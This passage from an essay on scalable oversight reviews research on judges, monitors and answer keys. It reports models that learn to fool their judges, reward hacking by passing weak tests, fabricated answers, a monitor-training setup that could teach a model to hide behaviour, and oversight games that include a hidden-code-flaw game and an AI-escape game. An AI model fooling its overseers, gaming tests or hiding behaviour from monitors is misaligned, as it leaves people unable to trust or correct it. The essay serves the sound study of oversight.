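Sandwiching also tests people on a model that nobody has trained to win their approval. In Kenton's experiment, the judge was fairly good at telling right solutions from wrong ones when training began, but got worse as the solver learned what the judge would accept. An overseer could therefore do well in a sandwiching test and still become unreliable once a company trains a model on their ratings. A better test would measure the overseer's accuracy again during training.

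In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight fails as AI systems grow more capable relative to their overseers. They had AI models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. The overseer had to judge a debate, find a hidden flaw in code, identify a secret "Mafia" player, or stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

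They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer has rating G at a game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would therefore win about 9% of the time. The team then worked out how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, also measured in Elo points. They estimated that with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The rates fall further as the gap widens, although the debate rate levels off at about 50%, which a judge could achieve by guessing.

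These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each worked 80% of the time, all three would work only 51% of the time.

The figures are too uncertain to use as forecasts. They come from straight lines fitted to the results of games between AI models, with no human overseers. The measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer, so it partly reflects the same kind of approval that can be misleading in training. In the code game, more capable models created working flaws more often but were no better at hiding them.

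### When the answer key is wrong

Every test of oversight needs a way to decide which answers are false. Researchers usually rely on experts for this, but experts are becoming a less reliable standard as models improve. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from leading theoretical physicists. A specialist in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring area would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

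Several of the model's answers were first counted as wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the physicists' own solutions. The physicists had chosen the problems themselves, in fields where they were among the world's leading experts.

Answer keys for code can be faulty too. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the arguments exposed cases where the tests did not match the written task.

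Errors in an answer key matter more as models get better. Suppose a key is wrong on 3% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 60% of the time, only about 4% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the model is right 98% of the time, about 60% of them are. An examiner who treats every disagreement with the key as the model's error would then be wrong about most of them.

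Rechecking answers that differ from the key is a good way to find such errors, but rechecking only those answers creates a bias, because it can only raise the model's score. When the model and the expert make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, which makes a chance match unlikely, but a tempting error in the method could still lead both the model and the expert to the same wrong number.

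### Specialists, AI help or mechanical checks?

One response is to recruit specialists and give each one work from their own field. In the worked example, this reverses the model's incentive to fabricate. Specialists can also notice omissions. In Wen's experiment, rewarding correctness produced errors that were less misleading, which supports spending more on accurate labels.

Expertise is narrow. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and a single expert might struggle even with all the problems on one theme. A company would therefore need to find the right specialist for almost every question, since a physicist from the wrong area may be closer to a novice than to an expert. If checking took as long as solving, 1,000 such problems could occupy one person for more than four years. But more time can sometimes substitute for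 specialists. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

Shah and colleagues favour another response, which is to use AI to strengthen human oversight. The best argument for this is that AI help can improve along with the systems being overseen, while the number of specialists can't grow nearly as fast. Kenton's results give the approach some support. With a weaker judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy almost to the level of a stronger judge without one.

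The best argument against this approach is that developers may not notice when it stops working. Kenton's team could see the judge getting worse because they compared its verdicts with an answer key. For a research plan or a medical recommendation, a company may see only that the reward is rising, which could happen whether the model was improving or learning to fool the judge. The word limit that kept Kenton's critic under control might also need to change for another model or subject.

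A more cautious policy is to rely on AI systems only for work that a machine can check, such as calculations with known answers, code with thorough tests, and proofs. A persuasive explanation can't make a false proof pass a sound proof checker. Kenton's solver also reached its highest accuracy when a program checked its answers. As AI systems make formal proofs easier to produce, this policy would rule out less work.

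It would still rule out most of what people ask chatbots, and much of science. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists have to construct a theory, choose a good question and turn it into a calculation before there is an answer to verify. A weak mechanical check also makes reward hacking more likely. In Wen's programming experiment, a program determined the reward during training by running the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to pass simple tests, and people who wrote similar tests then approved its faulty code.

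### Measuring fabrications separately from training

A company can use different overseers for training and evaluation. If it uses the same ones, any weakness in their judgement that the model learned to exploit in training can also inflate its evaluation results. Shah and colleagues raise a related concern about automatic monitors that watch for bad behaviour. They suggest that developers may want to avoid training on a monitor's verdicts, because the system could learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

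Specialists may therefore be most useful for checking a random sample of answers that the company never uses in training. Their flags alone would not give the fabrication rate, because they miss some fabrications and flag some sound answers. But if they also check a batch of answers whose accuracy is already known, the company can estimate their hit and false-alarm rates and correct for both:

share that is false = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

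Suppose 10% of a model's answers are false. The expert from the worked example would flag 17% of all answers, and the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The novice would flag 22%, and the formula again gives 10%.

With a sample of 500 answers, the expert's estimate would typically be accurate to within about 5 percentage points and the novice's to within about 18. Novices would have to check about 15 times as many answers to match the expert's precision. That might still be cheaper than hiring specialists, but it works only if overseers catch natural fabrications about as often as the ones in the test batch. If training has taught the model to make errors that novices rarely notice, their hit rate will be lower than it was in the test, and the company will underestimate how often the model fabricates.
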